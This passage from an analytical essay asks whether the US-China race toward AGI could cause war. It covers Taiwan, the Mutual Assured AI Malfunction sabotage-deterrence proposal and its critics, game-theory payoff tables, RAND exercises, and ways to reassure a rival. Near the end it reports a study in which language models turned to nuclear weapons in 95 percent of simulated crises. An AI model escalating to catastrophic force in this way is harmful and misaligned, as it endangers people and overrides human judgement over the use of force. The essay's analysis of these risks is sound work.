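
Capturing Taiwan's chip plants would probably not help China much. The fighting could wreck the plants, and they depend on foreign machines, materials and software that other countries would stop supplying. But a war could also cut off American companies' supply of the chips, which might matter more. In the earlier example of an embargo, the trailing state fell from a fifth to a fortieth of its rival's compute in three years. If a war stopped new supplies to both sides, the trailing state would still have a fifth. A war over Taiwan could therefore slow the widening of the gap for longer than bombing a few data centres would. It would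 not close the gap, because existing chips would keep working and factories elsewhere, including some in the United States, would keep making more.

If Chinese leaders expected AI to make American forces much better, they might also think their chance of taking Taiwan itself was about to fall, and nuclear weapons would not ease that fear. Fearon guesses that AGI would help defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground or water, where they are exposed to accurate fire. A Chinese planner who agreed would have a reason to attack before those defences were ready, but would also see that the defender's drones and missiles were already formidable. Fearon adds that if China were first to use AGI for targeting, it could find it easier to disable American forces in the region early in a war. If so, a China that expected to catch up would have reason to wait.

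China wanted Taiwan long before the AI race began, just as Pakistan wanted Kashmir before India began rearming. AI would be more likely to affect the timing of an attack than to be the reason for it.

A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on data centres that neither side would have begun with. Mueller notes that in such a war, China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on it or to weaken its forces. Delaney similarly writes that strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting.

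### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some writers think governments should plan to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, using methods that range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. This threat would deter states from trying to race ahead, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear powers from attacking each other.

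"Superintelligence Strategy" presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both as a description of how states will behave and as a situation worth preserving. It combines MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive. If the paper is right, a trailing state would have a good reason to attack if the leader tried to use AI to dominate other states, so the leader would avoid trying.

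Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then writing for RAND, replied in March 2025, and Mazarr has since restated their objections. They doubted that either state could carry out the threat on the scale required. They argued that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, or have a clear sign of when to attack. A state that sprinted to superintelligence before its rival acted could then prevent the attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the three writers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

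Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. The nuclear peace held because each side could still retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first.

The American attempt to deter Japan in 1941 supports the critics, because it gave Japan a reason to hurry. MAIM would give both sides a similar reason. The leader would want to get past the point where sabotage could stop it, and the trailing state would want to act before then. The AI race has no clear deadline now, but a policy of sabotage might create one.

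Delaney takes the proposal more seriously and splits it into three claims, each with a rough probability.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

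Multiplying the probabilities gives about 25 percent. Raising each by ten points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. The probabilities are one analyst's judgement and depend on a unilateral American race to superintelligence, so they are not comparable with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely. The sabotage Delaney describes can also succeed without a war.

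Delaney answers some of the critics' objections by arguing that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. Russia, for example, is more careful because it cannot be sure which flights into NATO airspace would lead NATO to shoot. China could also start with minor sabotage, which would show Washington what China would not tolerate and leave time to negotiate. Signaling limits worked badly in 1941, when Washington and Tokyo each read the other's warnings as proof of hostility, but they did negotiate until the last weeks before the war.

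Delaney's estimate also depends on the United States noticing and believing the warnings. US leaders might think China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

Mazarr's alternative assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country mastery over the rest. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines public commitments not to attack the other side's AI programme with better intelligence, continued investment, and protection of AI infrastructure and society. Both the critics' case against MAIM and the case for this alternative are weaker if progress is sudden. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not show that a sudden jump is coming, but it makes one harder to rule out.

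Sarah Kreps, in the collection that bears her name, thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states may misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Bargaining theory suggests instead that a slower shift is safer, because it gives the rising state time to compensate its rival. Brundage also disagrees with Kreps, because he thinks haste leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security.

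### Exercises and models

RAND has also studied the problem with role-playing exercises and game theory. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise called *Two Moonshots*, in which participants advised the American president in an imaginary crisis. They learned that the Chinese Communist Party had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support. RAND ran the exercise six times.

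Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about falling behind China than about AI's dangers to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

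This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about AGI drive the danger. In the exercise, people given the same facts gave opposite advice. But all the players were on the American side, so the six runs don't directly show how Beijing would react to falling behind. The participants also had nothing to lose, and real presidents have often been more cautious than their advisers.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by harming the other whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Root finds that cooperation would bring the most growth, but that rational players would sabotage each other. Some invented payoffs show the logic:

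| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3 for each | 1 for the US, 4 for China |
| **United States sabotages** | 4 for the US, 1 for China | 2 for each |

Whatever China does, the United States gains one point by sabotaging, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and get 2 points each instead of 3. Root then adds the prospect of AGI-based "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play often helps cooperation because players can punish cheating in the next round, but in a race for AGI, a country that cheats might win before the other could punish it.

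The outlook improves when Root includes the growing risks of AI, such as misuse or loss of control. Suppose these risks lower each side's payoff by 2 points whenever either side turns to sabotage. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so neither state has a reason to cheat while it trusts the other. Mutual sabotage also remains stable, because a state that cooperates while its rival sabotages gets −1, compared with 0 if it sabotages too, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

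Another RAND model leads to a similar conclusion. In it, the two countries have an incentive to develop AI faster until they can coordinate, which requires a shared understanding of AI's dangers.

Such models show what follows from a set of payoffs, but not whether American or Chinese leaders see the payoffs that way. If nuclear weapons make an AGI monopoly worth much less than the models assume, the first table is the wrong one. Computer simulations of leaders are no better a guide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, far more often than governments have in real ones.

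### Could the leader make a promise worth believing?

A trailing state would have little reason to attack if it trusted the leader not to abuse AGI. Delaney doubts that the United States could say or do anything beforehand that would bind it afterwards, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. This is a more extreme form of the commitment problem than in Fearon's model, where the rising state's advantage is limited and the declining state can still threaten to fight. A state with a decisive advantage would face no threat.

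Delaney discusses a proposal to build the promise into the technology. The United States could write into its models' instructions that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a model without that rule. China would still have to verify that no model lacked the rule, and Washington might not want to limit itself this way.

Inspections would be difficult for the same reason. Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military AI look alike and are so closely mixed that inspectors could not check an agreement without seeing economic and military secrets. Nuclear inspectors had an easier job because power plants reveal little about a country's other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members agree to make military AI systems recognisably different, for example by using separate hardware. This would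 help with some military uses, but not with the fear that one country's AGI would outclass everything else.

The older remedy is to compensate a declining state with something the rising state cannot take back. Chips are a fairly good example, since those already in China would keep working whatever the US government decided later. Shared research is even harder to withdraw. Both would strengthen China, which is the purpose of compensation and also why American officials object to it. Compensation also works only if China's leaders fear a decisive American lead. If they don't, the United States would be strengthening China to prevent an attack that was never likely.

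Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the United States could reassure rivals by deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack. Mueller points out that this would be hard to arrange, because the infrastructure is large, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies. Vulnerability also reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to matter. A government cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability, so it must judge which would do more to prevent an attack.

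Frelinger and Mueller favour a protective strategy, Rideout, which would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare American forces to counter new AI-based weapons as they appear. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down, and it does not depend on trusting Beijing. Spare data centres threaten nobody, and they would make a strike unattractive even to a frightened government because it would achieve little.

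If China regards sabotage as its last safeguard against American dominance, it might attack American data centres before the United States finishes protecting them, as Japan attacked before the American bombers in the Philippines were ready. The risk seems smaller than in 1941, because China's nuclear weapons protect its survival whether or not it can damage the data centres. It would be smaller still if Washington also offered some of the reassurance that Mueller and Mazarr propose, such as openness about its plans and a public pledge not to attack Chinese AI projects.

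Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that a rival will believe actions over words. Rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, so that both sides lose something if either breaks the arrangement. Mueller also advises American officials not to exaggerate what AGI will do for their country's power. But companies that need investors have a strong motive to exaggerate, and they influence public expectations much more than the government does.

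In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2026 the two countries' leaders ordered a channel for officials to discuss AI. Neither step limits how fast either country can develop AI or what it can do with a lead. But a channel can make it less likely that a government mistakes ordinary progress for a breakthrough and decides that it has only weeks to act. Russia and Japan had an open channel in 1903 but used it too slowly, and they went to war in February 1904.

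National pride could limit what the talks achieve. Strange Cities' *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's causes of war to rapid AI progress, suggests that leaders may refuse to give up any sovereignty even when coordination requires it, out of conviction or fear of looking unpatriotic. Tojo refused to withdraw Japanese troops from China for similar reasons. Beijing and Washington have not yet asked each other for such a painful concession.
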